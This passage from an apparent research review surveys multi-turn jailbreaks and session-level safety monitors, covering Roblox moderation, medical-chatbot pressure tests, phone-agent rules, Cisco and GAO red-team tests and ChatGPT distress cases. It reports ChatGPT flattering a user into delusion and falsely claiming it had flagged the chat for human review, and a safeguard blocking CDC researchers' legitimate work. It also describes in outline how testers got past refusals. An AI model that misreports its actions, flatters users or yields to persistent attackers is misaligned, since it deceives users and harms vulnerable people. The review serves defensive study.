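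The later test, in the last column of the table, uses these attacks and 222 ordinary three-turn chats. Because both have the same number of turns, CRA-Net can't use turn count, the most obvious shortcut, to tell them apart. But the test doesn't control for the number of tokens, and CRA-Net's inputs include the length of each reply, so it could still have used length as a clue.

GPT-4 wrote most of the CoSafe attack conversations, although Mishra and colleagues describe them as human-written and present the result as evidence that CRA-Net works beyond artificial data. Yu and colleagues had GPT-4 expand single harmful prompts from an existing collection into conversations, and edited by hand only where GPT-4's own safeguards interfered. The attacks are new to CRA-Net and were produced differently from its training data, but the test gives little evidence of how a human attacker would behave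 over many turns.

### Does a conversation need its own detector?

Qwen3Guard's score of 0.997 on the CoSafe attacks weakens the case for a special session layer. This small, general-purpose guard model had no training on the researchers' benchmark, yet it ranked the conversations better than the system designed for this problem. Llama Guard 3 did much worse, so not every guard model is good enough. But the result suggests that letting a capable filter read the whole conversation matters most.

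Mishra and colleagues accept that Qwen3Guard is more accurate. They recommend CRA-Net where operators need an explanation for each alert or a score after every turn with very little computation. CRA-Net itself takes 0.2 milliseconds for eight turns, but computing the three signals takes 73 milliseconds per turn in an eight-turn conversation and about 1.7 seconds per turn in a 128-turn conversation, because the software reprocesses the earlier text each time. Llama Guard 3 processed an entire eight-turn conversation in 84 milliseconds. Unless the software reuses its earlier computations, CRA-Net's speed advantage could disappear in long conversations, where it would matter most.

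Qwen3Guard's score has limits too. The conversations had only three turns, and the researchers had removed ordinary chats with unsafe keywords, so a filter could score well by noticing a dangerous topic without connecting the turns. The false alarm rate is also unclear, because the paper lists it as 100% at the threshold that catches 90% of attacks, which is mathematically incompatible with an AUROC of 0.997. In LongGuard's test, a larger Qwen3Guard model missed most harmful passages in the longest texts.

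More demanding attacks also reduce its advantage. In *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions*, Lin, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested defenses against an attack that hides its goal behind related, harmless-looking questions. Against one small chatbot model, the attack succeeded 77.3% of the time with no defense and 63.5% with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. THRD, a safeguard designed to track conversations, lowered the success rate to 48.7%. This is some evidence that specialized detectors help, but an attack that works about half the time is still a serious problem.

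THRD combines the risk of each turn, the history and an assessment of the reply into one score, in which older evidence counts for less. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) criticizes this and similar designs for reducing a whole conversation to a single number. Giving older evidence less weight also helps a user who is willing to wait.

Lin and colleagues propose forecasting the harm. After each turn, their system estimates the probability that the conversation will become unsafe at each later turn, up to a fixed limit. It predicted 88.3% of failures, on average 2.4 turns ahead, with a false alarm rate of 12.3%. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, the system would raise about 140 false alarms for each correct forecast. With that many false alarms, an operator could use the forecasts to send conversations to a more careful filter, but not to block them.

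### Moderated chat on Roblox

Platforms where people talk to each other faced this problem before chatbots did. Roblox is a gaming platform used by many children, and its filter replaces forbidden words in chat with hash signs. For *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, Kaushik and Hasan (2026) recorded 336 hours of public chat, as it appeared on screen after filtering, in four popular games during 2024 and 2025. They collected 2.04 million messages from 105,214 users.

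In some of the conversations that got through the filter, one player said they wanted to see another and, over several ordinary-looking messages, came to ask for an address. Questions about age or accounts on other apps also became worrying only in the context of the surrounding messages. The researchers also studied 94 users whose messages the filter had repeatedly masked. These users most often got around it by splitting the blocked content over several lines, so that no line contained enough to trigger it. This is a simple form of fragmentation. Another person can easily put the pieces together, but in an attack on a chatbot, the model may have to do it.

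Having a language model read whole conversations left much of the problem unsolved. The researchers divided the chat into blocks of 50 messages, partly because models tend to overlook information in the middle of longer text. They tested several models on 2,000 blocks that they had labeled by hand. The best, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, found 71% of the unsafe blocks, but only 31% of the blocks it flagged were unsafe. In their main analysis, the researchers checked 80 conversations flagged for grooming and found that 26 were false alarms. Grooming that takes place over weeks wouldn't fit into one block.

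The study shows that harmful conversations get past the filter, but doesn't give the filter's miss rate. Kaushik and Hasan treat their findings as a lower bound because their own model missed over a quarter of the unsafe blocks. They could also observe only Roblox's on-screen filter, not the other system it runs in the background.

That system, Sentinel, has been running since late 2024. TechSpot reported that Matt Kaufman, Roblox's chief safety officer, told the Associated Press that the older filters judged one or a few lines at a time, while grooming becomes apparent over a very long period. Sentinel compares each message with examples of harmless chat and of chat that moderators removed for endangering children. Sentinel then combines these weak signals over a rolling window of the user's recent messages, according to ROOST, an organization that distributes open-source safety tools.

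Sentinel doesn't rely on averages because a few suspicious messages barely change the average when most are harmless (Roblox, 2025). Instead, it measures skewness, which is high when a few unusual values stretch a distribution to one side. If two of a user's 100 messages score 1 and the rest score 0, the average is only 0.02, but the skewness is about 6.9. If half of them score 1, the skewness is zero, so skewness alone would miss this user. Sentinel therefore also flags users whose messages strongly match the harmful examples, and it corrects for how much users write so that talkative ones don't look riskier.

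Sentinel only flags users, and trained analysts then review them. In the first half of 2025, it helped Roblox submit about 1,200 reports of possible child exploitation to the US clearinghouse for such cases. Those reports are good evidence that tracking users over time finds cases worth investigating, but they don't show how many innocent users the analysts had to clear.

### What session-level scoring costs

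False alarms are the most immediate problem. Long, legitimate work has many of the features that these systems look for. A programmer moves from one task to another, a biographer collects facts about one person, and a security engineer asks a series of related questions about attacks. Mishra and colleagues judge each conversation by its highest score so far, which can never fall. A mistaken flag can also affect everything the user does afterward, not just one message. The researchers therefore suggest starting with a warning or a question about the user's purpose. If the risk remains, the system can ask for confirmation or switch to a more cautious model, and it should end the session only as a last resort.

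A session-level filter also creates a privacy risk, because it has to keep either the conversation or a record of what matters in it. In the address example, that record would link the person's name, employer, neighborhood and street. The filter would be building the profile it was meant to prevent, about someone who may never have used the chatbot. Deleting old entries reduces this risk, but the filter could then miss a fact from turn 5 that becomes sensitive at turn 45.

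An attacker can also open a new chat. If the user in the example asked the first four questions in one chat and the last four in another, the accumulated scores would end at 0.07 and 0.18. Both are below the warning level of 0.20, but the user would have all eight facts.

Catching this requires tracking the user across conversations, as ChatGPT's safety notes do for people in distress. Kaushik and Hasan recommend a similar approach for Roblox. Because judging every conversation continuously would take too much computing power, they suggest reserving slower, more capable models for users the filter has already caught several times, and sharing that history across games. A small group of users accounted for most of the masked messages, so this could work well against repeat offenders. It would do little against someone who has never triggered the filter or who opens a new account.

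## Tests of four or five turns that compare safeguards

Asking again after a refusal and pushing a little harder is simpler than spreading a harmful request over many innocent messages, and it can work early in a conversation. In Salmani and Lewis's hundred-message test, the average share of safe replies had halved by the sixth reply. The models had no safeguard beyond their trained refusals, so the test couldn't show whether an added one would have held up better. Two experiments from 2026 each compare the same models with and without one added safeguard over four turns. One adds a filter, and the other adds a safety rule to the prompt.

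### Four turns of pressure on a medical chatbot

*MultiTurnPSB* (Sheoran and Hao, 2026) started with 466 questions that a patient might ask a chatbot, such as what dose of a drug to take or whether vaccines cause autism. After the first reply, a simulated user pushed back three times, using urgency, claims of medical authority and emotional appeals. The model under test received the whole conversation at every turn. It had no system prompt and no filter, so its replies reflected its training alone. GPT-4o-mini scored each reply from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (a full violation), and the researchers counted a score of 3 or more as unsafe.

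The user's follow-up messages came in three versions. The first was written in advance. In the second, a language model reworded the messages to fit the conversation but kept the same tactics in the same order. In the third, the live version, GPT-4o-mini read the conversation and chose its own tactics. The table shows the share of unsafe replies.

| Model under test | Follow-up messages | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
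|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | Written in advance | 34.5% | 50.9% | 60.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Reworded | 34.3% | 54.9% | 54.5% | 59.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Live | 34.8% | 77.7% | 77.5% | 78.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Live | 31.8% | 28.3% | 10.5% | 4.1% |

Against the live attacker, GPT-4.1-mini's rate of unsafe replies rose by 44 percentage points, 43 of them at turn 2. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a similar test of 22 models in Japanese, also reports the largest drop in safety at turn 2, when the median safety score fell from about 9.5 to 6.5. It fell to 5.5 at turn 3.

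Most of GPT-4.1-mini's unsafe replies were partial failures. At turn 4, 367 of its 466 replies scored 3 or more, but only 38 got the worst score. 35% of its first replies were already unsafe, partly because the model was willing to diagnose people without any pressure. Requests for a diagnosis accounted for 69 of those 162 unsafe replies. Persistence had its largest effect on health misinformation, where the unsafe share rose from 15% to 84%.

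Sheoran and Hao attribute the live attacker's success to its freedom to choose tactics, because rewording a fixed sequence of messages hardly helped. But about half of the live attacker's messages at turn 2 only restated the request in general terms, so getting GPT-4.1-mini to comply evidently took little persuasion.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 started at nearly the same level as GPT-4.1-mini and became safer with every turn. By turn 4, GPT-4.1-mini gave unsafe replies 19 times as often as Claude. Claude pointed out the user's manipulation in 0.9% of its first replies and 38.8% of its fourth replies. Its earlier refusals may also have helped by giving it examples to copy.

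The size of this gap depends on the attacker. At turn 2, 49.4% of Claude's replies were unsafe when another copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the follow-ups, compared with 28.3% when GPT-4o-mini wrote them. The rate against real attacks may be slightly higher than 49.4%, because in 37 of the 466 conversations the attacking copy refused to write an attack and the software passed its refusal to the other copy as the user's message. If none of those 37 led to an unsafe reply, the rate was about 54%. The attacking copy refused in more than half of the conversations by turn 4, so the later results don't show whether Claude would have recovered against a more skillful attacker.

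The study also didn't include harmless users who persisted. Someone who keeps asking because they are frightened and can't reach a doctor may look much like the simulated attacker. Claude's increasingly suspicious replies were appropriate in this test, but Sheoran and Hao didn't measure how often it would accuse a real patient of manipulation.

### A filter that names the wrong danger

The researchers then added an input filter to GPT-4.1-mini. The filter is a language model prompted to sort each message into one of five kinds of medical harm or a harmless category. It reads the earlier conversation as well as the new message. When it detects harm, the chatbot still answers, but the software first puts a short warning in front of the user's message. The warning names the danger and the behavior expected of the chatbot.

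The table shows how the filter classified the live attacks, followed by the share of unsafe replies with and without its warnings.

| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct kind of harm | 95.5% | 62.4% | 52.8% | 48.5% |
| Wrong kind of harm | 3.7% | 30.5% | 44.6% | 50.0% |
| Classified as harmless | 0.9% | 7.1% | 2.6% | 1.5% |
| Unsafe replies without warnings | 34.8% | 77.7% | 77.5% | 78.8% |
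| Unsafe replies with warnings | 17.2% | 46.1% | 29.0% | 26.6% |

Sheoran and Hao report a "severe accuracy degradation", which is the fall from 95.5% to 48.5% in the first row. Accuracy fell mostly because the filter often chose the wrong category; at turn 4 it missed only 1.5% of the attacks. Two thirds of the wrong labels were for unlicensed medical practice, probably because a user who presses for specific help starts to sound like someone asking for a prescription. The chatbot still received a warning, so the wrong label did limited damage.

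However, a low miss rate is easy to achieve, because a filter that answered "unlicensed practice" every time would miss nothing. It would also name the right category for about 21% of the original questions. The researchers didn't test long harmless conversations, so their results don't show whether the filter could still recognize harmless messages at turn 4.

They measured false alarms on 100 single prompts instead. GPT-4.1-mini, used as the filter, flagged 45 of them, and Claude Sonnet flagged 16. The prompts come from XSTest, a collection of safe questions that look unsafe, so ordinary patients would probably trigger fewer false alarms. Still, 45% is far too high for a filter that blocks messages. For a filter that adds a warning, the harm from false alarms depends on how much the warning worsens answers to harmless questions, which the study doesn't cover.

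The false alarm rate that goes with the 52-point reduction at turn 4 is also uncertain, because it is unclear which model was the filter. According to the paper, it was GPT-4.1-mini. But in the test on single prompts, GPT-4.1-mini categorized 88% of the harmful questions correctly and missed 5.4%, while Claude Sonnet categorized 95.3% correctly and missed 0.9%. Turn 1 of the conversations uses the same questions, and its results match Claude's almost exactly. If Claude was the filter, the reduction came with false alarms on 16% of the harmless prompts.

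Most of the remaining failures happened after the filter had flagged the attack. At turn 4, 26.6% of replies were unsafe even with the warnings. If the filter missed as few attacks in those conversations as in the ones without warnings, at least 25 of those 26.6 percentage points came from replies in which GPT-4.1-mini gave unsafe help despite receiving a warning. Better detection would therefore help little, while a stronger response to each flag, such as blocking, could help much more. Blocking is only practical, however, if false alarms are rare.

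The warnings remained effective as the conversation continued, removing 51% of unsafe replies at turn 1, 41% at turn 2 and 66% at turn 4. Each flagged message triggered a new warning, so the method resembles re-injection. It may even work without a filter, because the filter flagged 98.5% of attacks at turn 4 and nearly every message therefore already carried a warning. A control with the same general warning on every message would show what the filter contributes.

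### One safety rule for agents that operate a phone

In *Alignment Is Local*, An, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested a rule given once, at the start of the context, to agents that look at a screenshot and respond with actions such as taps. The researchers prepared 43 cases from real phone screens in which the user wants something harmful, such as private information about another person or a change to someone else's account. The system prompt described the job in every run, and in half of the runs it also included a short instruction to refuse risky operations and anything that violates privacy, exceeds the agent's permissions or skips a required confirmation.

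For each case, the researchers wrote four single requests and two four-turn conversations, or chains, for a total of 172 single requests and 86 chains. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether the agent's answers materially advanced the harmful goal, and two researchers then reviewed every verdict without knowing which model had produced the answer. The table shows the attack success rate.

| Model | No rule, single request | No rule, four-turn chain | With rule, single request | With rule, four-turn chain |
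|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.1% | 62.8% | 14.5% | 34.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.7% | 53.5% | 23.8% | 44.2% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 76.7% | 79.1% | 37.2% | 58.1% |

With the rule in place, moving from a single request to a chain raised the success rate by 20 to 21 points for every model. Claude did worse over four turns with the rule (44.2%) than on single requests without it (33.7%). An and colleagues take this as a sign that a multi-turn conversation can undo the rule's benefit.

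The single requests and the chains used the same cases, screenshots and harmful goals, with the same balance of open and disguised requests. The wording differed, though, because the chains approached the goal in steps. Scoring also covered four replies per chain, any of which could fail, but only one per single request. An and colleagues warn that the two measures aren't interchangeable.

More chances could explain the whole rise. If guarded Claude had a 23.8% risk of failing on each of four independent replies, the chance of at least one failure would be

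1 − (1 − 0.238)⁴ ≈ 66%.

The observed rate was 44.2%, and every other chain result in the table is also below the figure this calculation gives. The calculation doesn't rule out erosion, because the replies weren't independent and the early steps of a chain were probably milder than a full request. But it does show that a 20-point rise isn't enough to establish erosion. A breakdown by turn would be much better evidence. The researchers recorded the turn at which each chain first became unsafe, but their tables combine all four turns.

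The comparison between guarded and unguarded Claude is also statistically weak. A difference as large as that between 38 of 86 chains and 58 of 172 single requests would arise by chance about one time in ten, even if all the chains and requests were independent.

### Whether the rule or the model gave way

The rule's effect is easier to assess by comparing chains with the rule to chains without it. On single requests, the rule lowered the success rate by 40 points for Qwen, 10 for Claude and 26 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In chains, it lowered the rate by 21, 9 and 28 points. By this measure, the rule lost about half its benefit on Qwen and almost none on the other two. Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol failed more often in chains than on single requests, with or without the rule, so most of that increase came from the models' own judgment or from the extra chances to fail.

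Qwen's result may be partly an artifact of how weak it was to begin with. Without the rule, it already failed on 77% of single requests, so its unguarded rate couldn't rise by another 20 points or more, as the others' did. One way to allow for this is to convert each chain result into an average risk per reply. If P is the share of chains that succeed and every reply carries the same risk h, then

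h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/4).

For Qwen, this gives a failure rate of 32% per reply without the rule and 20% with it, a cut of 40%, compared with 51% on single requests. The rule cut Claude's failures by 22% per reply and 29% on single requests, and GPT-5.6 Sol's by 54% and 64%. By this calculation, the rule was somewhat less effective in the chains than on single requests for all three models, by similar amounts. With only 86 chains per condition, neither calculation is conclusive, and for Claude the rule's entire effect in the chains is a difference of eight conversations.

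The rule also appeared to work better when the user stated the harmful goal openly. Under the rule, disguised single requests succeeded more often than open ones on all three models. The gap was 9 points for Qwen but 3.5 points, or three requests out of 86, for each of the other two. Without the rule, open requests had succeeded slightly more often on Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol. This pattern makes sense if the rule prompts a model to look for stated intentions, but the evidence for it is thin.

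With the rule in place, Qwen and Claude refused none of the 23 harmless tasks that resembled the harmful ones. With so few tasks, the true refusal rate could still be as high as 12%. The researchers also scored only the agents' answers, not what they went on to do on a phone, where a later confirmation step might have stopped them.

These results and Sheoran and Hao's suggest that an added safeguard can keep much of its effect over four turns, even as the underlying model's own resistance weakens. The warning repeated with each flagged message held up better than the rule stated once. That fits the case for re-injection, but the studies differ in their models, tasks and scoring, so the repetition may not be the reason. A direct test would repeat the phone agents' rule before every message.

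### Cisco's tests of fifteen commercial models

Cisco's security researchers tested a much wider range of models but did not isolate the effect of any safeguard. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) covers 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. The researchers ran 2,006 single prompts on each model, 30,090 in total, and 6,986 multi-turn attacks across all the models. In the multi-turn attacks, the attacker could adapt to the model's answers, for example by reframing a refused request or adopting a role.

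Conley and Chang state that they measured base models, not deployed products with system prompts and content filters, although news coverage of the study often mentions chatbots. The results therefore mainly reflect trained refusals. Some filtering may still have taken place with closed models, because outsiders can reach them only through a company's own service. The table shows the attack success rate for nine of the models.

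| Model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

The other six models (four Claude models and two smaller versions of GPT-5.4) had multi-turn rates between 12% and 16%. A low score on single prompts didn't guarantee a low score on multi-turn attacks. GPT-5.4 had nearly the best single-prompt score, but its rate was nine times as high in the multi-turn test.

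The rates for Amazon's three Nova models fell, but conversation probably did not make them safer. The two tests used different attacks, and Cisco had deliberately filled the collection of single prompts with ones that often succeed. A model vulnerable to a particular prompt format would do badly on that collection and could do better against a persistent user who never used that format. For the models whose rates rose, the difference between the columns also reflects a change of attack as well as a change of length. Conley and Chang present their results as comparative, not causal.

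The multi-turn rates are also hard to translate into a risk per conversation, because they are shares of attacks, and the 6,986 attacks took place in 1,456 conversations, about 4.8 in each. For Claude Opus 4.5, 11.2% is about 52 successful attacks. Each model had roughly 97 conversations, and those successes could have occurred in as few as 11 of them or as many as 52. The share of conversations with at least one successful attack could therefore be anywhere from 11% to 54%. Attacks in the same conversation also tend to succeed or fail together, so the study's margins of error, which treat attacks as independent, are probably too narrow.

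The best-controlled comparison is between Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning on and off, because the model and the tests were otherwise the same. Turning reasoning on cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks from 88.3% to 43.5%, and of single-prompt attacks from 34.2% to 24.0%. This setting, which users may never see, made more difference than any guardrail in the phone study, though the tests are too different for a close comparison. Reasoning is off by default, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*.

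The kind of attack mattered less than the model. Averaged over all the models, success rates for the five main strategies ranged from 20% to 30%. Most results for particular subjects are based on five attacks per model, which is too few to compare subjects. Conley and Chang used success labels from Cisco's existing data without rechecking them, so their study does not estimate how often the labels are wrong.

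Cisco has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells security products for AI systems, under the name AI Defense, and customers who doubt that models are safe on their own have more reason to buy them. The report also directs readers to a leaderboard on the AI Defense site. This doesn't make the measurements wrong, but independent replication would be valuable, especially because Cisco chose the attacks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not responded publicly when the news site Yellow.com published *Cisco Research Shows Frontier AI Models Failing Under Multi-Turn Attacks*.

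In July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that Cisco researchers had obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* repeated the story and gave success rates of 8% to 88% across 15 models. Those figures match the May study, where 88% is the result for Grok without reasoning, across all subjects. They shouldn't be read as success rates for questions about biological weapons, although the article's headline presents them that way. The article gives no sample size for the five-turn test and doesn't say whether the companies' usual filters were on. It is evidence that such failures happen, but it doesn't establish how often.

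Amy Chang, who leads the Cisco team, told the newspaper that no model can be completely protected from a persistent enough user. The Next Web also describes a drawback of stricter safeguards. During a hantavirus outbreak, Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were working with pathogen information.

### The Government Accountability Office's covert tests

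The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, tested finished products. In spring 2026, its staff covertly asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for help planning an attack. They randomly assigned two platforms to a homemade bomb scenario and two to a physical attack on the electrical grid. After doing research, conducting surveillance and interviewing experts, GAO considered the plans from all four platforms feasible. Each plan took less than 12 hours, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026.

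In every case, GAO's prompts triggered a safeguard, such as a refusal, the removal of information or an account suspension. The testers then got around these measures with common techniques. As in the medical study, where most unsafe replies followed a warning, the system detected a problem but didn't stop the user. The published summary doesn't separate trained refusals from filter blocks, so it is unclear which layer reacted and which later failed.

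Investigators tested each of the four platforms only once, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). Four successes in four attempts are statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as 40%. The tests can't rank the companies because GAO withheld which results came from which platform. They do show that determined testers could succeed on all four platforms, which matters for a safeguard meant to stop rare but very serious misuse.

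The 12-hour limit doesn't measure the length of the conversations, because testers may have spent much of that time reading answers or starting again. GAO also notes that the time needed varies with the subject and the user's experience. The results therefore can't show whether the safeguards weakened within a conversation or testers eventually found a gap through repeated attempts.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers don't concentrate on physical attacks on the grid, so GAO's success in that scenario is weak evidence about Anthropic's most heavily tested filters. It does show that a company can protect a few subjects well while users can still get dangerous help with others.

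GAO also found that the information in the plans was not new. The platforms helped by combining it into a workable plan within hours instead of weeks or months. A filter that looks for forbidden facts could easily miss this kind of harm.

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, which now runs Grok, told GAO that they continually test their systems, use several layers of protection, and have improved their models and safeguards since the tests. ABC News reported that Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of information technology and cybersecurity, acknowledged these assurances but told reporters that the technology can be dangerous in its current state. Repeating the same scenarios on current versions could help check the companies' claims, but GAO would need many more than one attempt per platform to distinguish a real improvement from a lucky result.

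## ChatGPT and users in distress

Unlike GAO's testers, people who turn to ChatGPT in a crisis usually aren't trying to get past safeguards, and they may keep talking to it for weeks. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 26, 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows, because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade." For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal thoughts, but give an answer that violates OpenAI's rules many messages later.

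In its statement, OpenAI attributed the decline in long conversations to trained behavior. It also described a separate problem: its filters had missed some content they should have blocked, usually because a classifier underestimated how serious it was. The company was adjusting the thresholds and did not connect these misses to conversation length. Dilution may have contributed to them, but the statement contains no evidence either way. The statement confirms that trained safeguards can weaken in a real product, but OpenAI gave no figures on how often or how soon this happens.

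According to the post, the system blocked replies that its classifiers flagged as violating the model's safety training, with stricter rules for minors, and suggested a break during very long sessions. If a user seemed to be planning to harm someone else, a small team reviewed the conversation and could ban the account or contact the police. OpenAI described no such review for users at risk of harming themselves, and said it did not refer those cases to the police, to respect users' privacy.

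### The Raine family's allegations

On the day of OpenAI's post, Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company over the death of their son Adam, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide in April 2025. They allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant over several months, validated his suicidal thoughts and gave him dangerous information. The *First Amended Complaint*, written by the family's law firm, Edelson PC, also describes what OpenAI's monitoring allegedly detected. These are the family's allegations, not court findings.

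According to the complaint, OpenAI's software estimated the probability that each message contained self-harm content, and flagged 377 messages. Of these, 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. The number of flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. The family alleges that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation, even after messages that scored above 90%.

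The rising count does not show whether the filter got better or worse at detecting danger. The family also alleges that Adam's use of ChatGPT grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. If a "chat" means one message from him, the number of flags grew at roughly the same rate as his use, and by the end the filter was flagging about 1% of his messages. Calculating a miss rate would require knowing how many messages it should have flagged.

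The complaint describes one clear miss, in which the last image Adam uploaded allegedly scored 0% for self-harm risk despite months of earlier warning signs. A filter that scores each image by itself can't take that history into account. The lawyers attribute the score to OpenAI's Moderation API, which outside developers can also use, so they may have run some of the tests themselves after Adam's death. Scores produced that way would show what OpenAI's technology could detect, but not what the company's systems recorded at the time.

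The family claims that in May 2024 OpenAI replaced an outright refusal to discuss self-harm with an instruction to let users feel heard and not to end the conversation. If so, a model that kept talking was partly following an instruction that applied from the first day, and some of the alleged behavior may not have been caused by safeguards eroding over time.

Edelson PC argues that OpenAI had tested for the wrong conditions, citing the company's later safety document for GPT-5. According to the firm, GPT-4o, the model Adam used, scored 100% on single prompts asking for self-harm instructions but 73.5% in multi-turn conversations. This drop is consistent with OpenAI's statement, but it can't be attributed to conversation length alone unless the two tests used equally difficult requests.

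OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In a court filing, the company said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts going back several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also told PolitiFact that the lawsuit quotes selected parts of the chats that need more context.

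Both sides' figures could be accurate. A hundred referrals would show that the model kept giving one trained response, but a model can recommend a hotline in one reply and give a harmful answer in another, as in OpenAI's own example. The number of referrals is therefore weak evidence of how safe the other replies were.

### A million words with Allan Brooks

A second case offers more direct evidence because Steven Adler, an outside researcher who had worked on safety at OpenAI, analyzed the transcripts with the user's permission. In May 2025, ChatGPT persuaded Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, that he had discovered a powerful new mathematical formula and that the fate of the world depended on him. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the exchange took about 300 hours over roughly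 three weeks.

Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, reports that OpenAI's safety classifiers repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. OpenAI had developed these classifiers with MIT researchers and released them publicly earlier that year. They check how the chatbot treats the user, for example whether it validates everything the user believes, whereas most of the filters covered so far look for dangerous requests or forbidden information.

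Adler later ran them on the transcripts. In a sample of 200 messages, they labeled more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% as affirming that he was unique, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*. If the sample was random, the first figure has a margin of error of about five percentage points.

The missing comparison is a bigger limitation than the sample size. ChatGPT agrees with people in many ordinary conversations, and these figures don't show how often the classifiers would flag those conversations. They also don't show whether ChatGPT became more agreeable as the conversation went on. If it agreed just as readily on the first day, the harm would have come from repetition rather than from weakening safeguards.

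However, even a classifier with many false alarms could have identified this conversation. Suppose, for illustration, that it flags 30% of ordinary replies, so a single flag is weak evidence. If its errors were independent, it would flag about 60 of 200 ordinary replies and only rarely more than 80, but it flagged at least 170 in Brooks's case. Real errors tend to cluster, so a company would have to use actual conversations to set the threshold for flags. Still, scoring whole sessions can produce a clear signal from a classifier that is too unreliable to block individual messages.

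It is unclear whether OpenAI was running these classifiers on live conversations at the time. Futurism pointed out that the company had not said it was. Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had classifiers capable of detecting the problem but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop." His test supports the claim that the classifiers could detect the problem, but it can't establish whether OpenAI received a signal and ignored it or never looked for one.

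Brooks himself warned people at OpenAI. Once he realized what had happened, he also asked ChatGPT to report the conversation. ChatGPT said it had, and later said the conversation was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident." Both claims were false. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't trigger a human review or see whether automatic systems have flagged a conversation.

Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support staff, described serious psychological harm and offered the full transcripts. The first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and the information in its memory. After he objected, he got a general message about AI errors. An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved ChatGPT's responses to people in distress.

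Brooks eventually escaped the delusion with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which could assess his ideas without three weeks of its own agreement and praise in the conversation. Adler recommends encouraging users to end long chats and start new ones. That would remove the earlier agreement from the context, although ChatGPT's memory feature could bring some of it back.

### When a flag leads to nothing

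A filter protects a user only if it detects the danger and the system then does something useful. If d is the share of dangerous moments that the filter detects and a is the share of those detections that lead to a suitable response, the share that gets a response is

d × a.

A system that detects 90% of dangerous moments and acts on 10% of its flags responds to 9% of those moments. Improving detection to 99% raises this to only 9.9%, but acting on half of the flags instead raises it to 45%. In LongGuard, the guard models detected less as the text grew. If the Raine family's account of the text messages is correct, the main problem in that case was a failure to act on flags, since the filter kept producing them and none stopped a conversation.

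The two failures need different fixes. Training a filter on long text, or having it read the text in pieces, can help if it misses danger. Neither helps if the system does nothing when the filter's score crosses the threshold. A company that monitors only its filter's accuracy could miss this second failure, because the accuracy would not drop.

A message about suicidal thoughts may be a request for help, so it is harder to decide how ChatGPT should respond to one than to a request about weapons or malware. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), the Raines want OpenAI to verify users' ages, require parental consent for minors, and automatically end conversations that turn to methods of suicide or self-harm. Ending only those conversations would still let users talk about how they feel. But it would cut some people off at a dangerous moment, so its value depends on whether the system also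 connects them with someone who can help.

Experts also often disagree about the right reply. Physicians and psychologists who evaluated ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI disagreed about whether an answer was desirable as much as 29% of the time, Platformer reported. This makes it harder to choose a response to a flag and to measure whether a new model is better than an old one.

### Rerouting and retraining

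When OpenAI detects that a ChatGPT user is in distress, it can route the user's messages to another model. By October 2025, OpenAI was sending many of these messages to GPT-5 Instant, which answers faster than the reasoning models OpenAI first used for this purpose, according to its *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025). The change applied when a user had selected a model without reasoning or had let ChatGPT choose.

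OpenAI's document gives no miss rate for the router. The new model also needs the earlier conversation to understand the user, so it may read the previous model's mistakes. In Salmani and Lewis's experiment, earlier unsafe replies may have contributed to later ones. Changing models does not remove that influence, though a better-trained model might resist it.

OpenAI also retrained the model behind ChatGPT. In October 2025, according to The Decoder, the company reported that the updated GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o in difficult mental health conversations and was more than 95% reliable in long ones. This suggests an improvement on the weakness OpenAI had acknowledged two months earlier.

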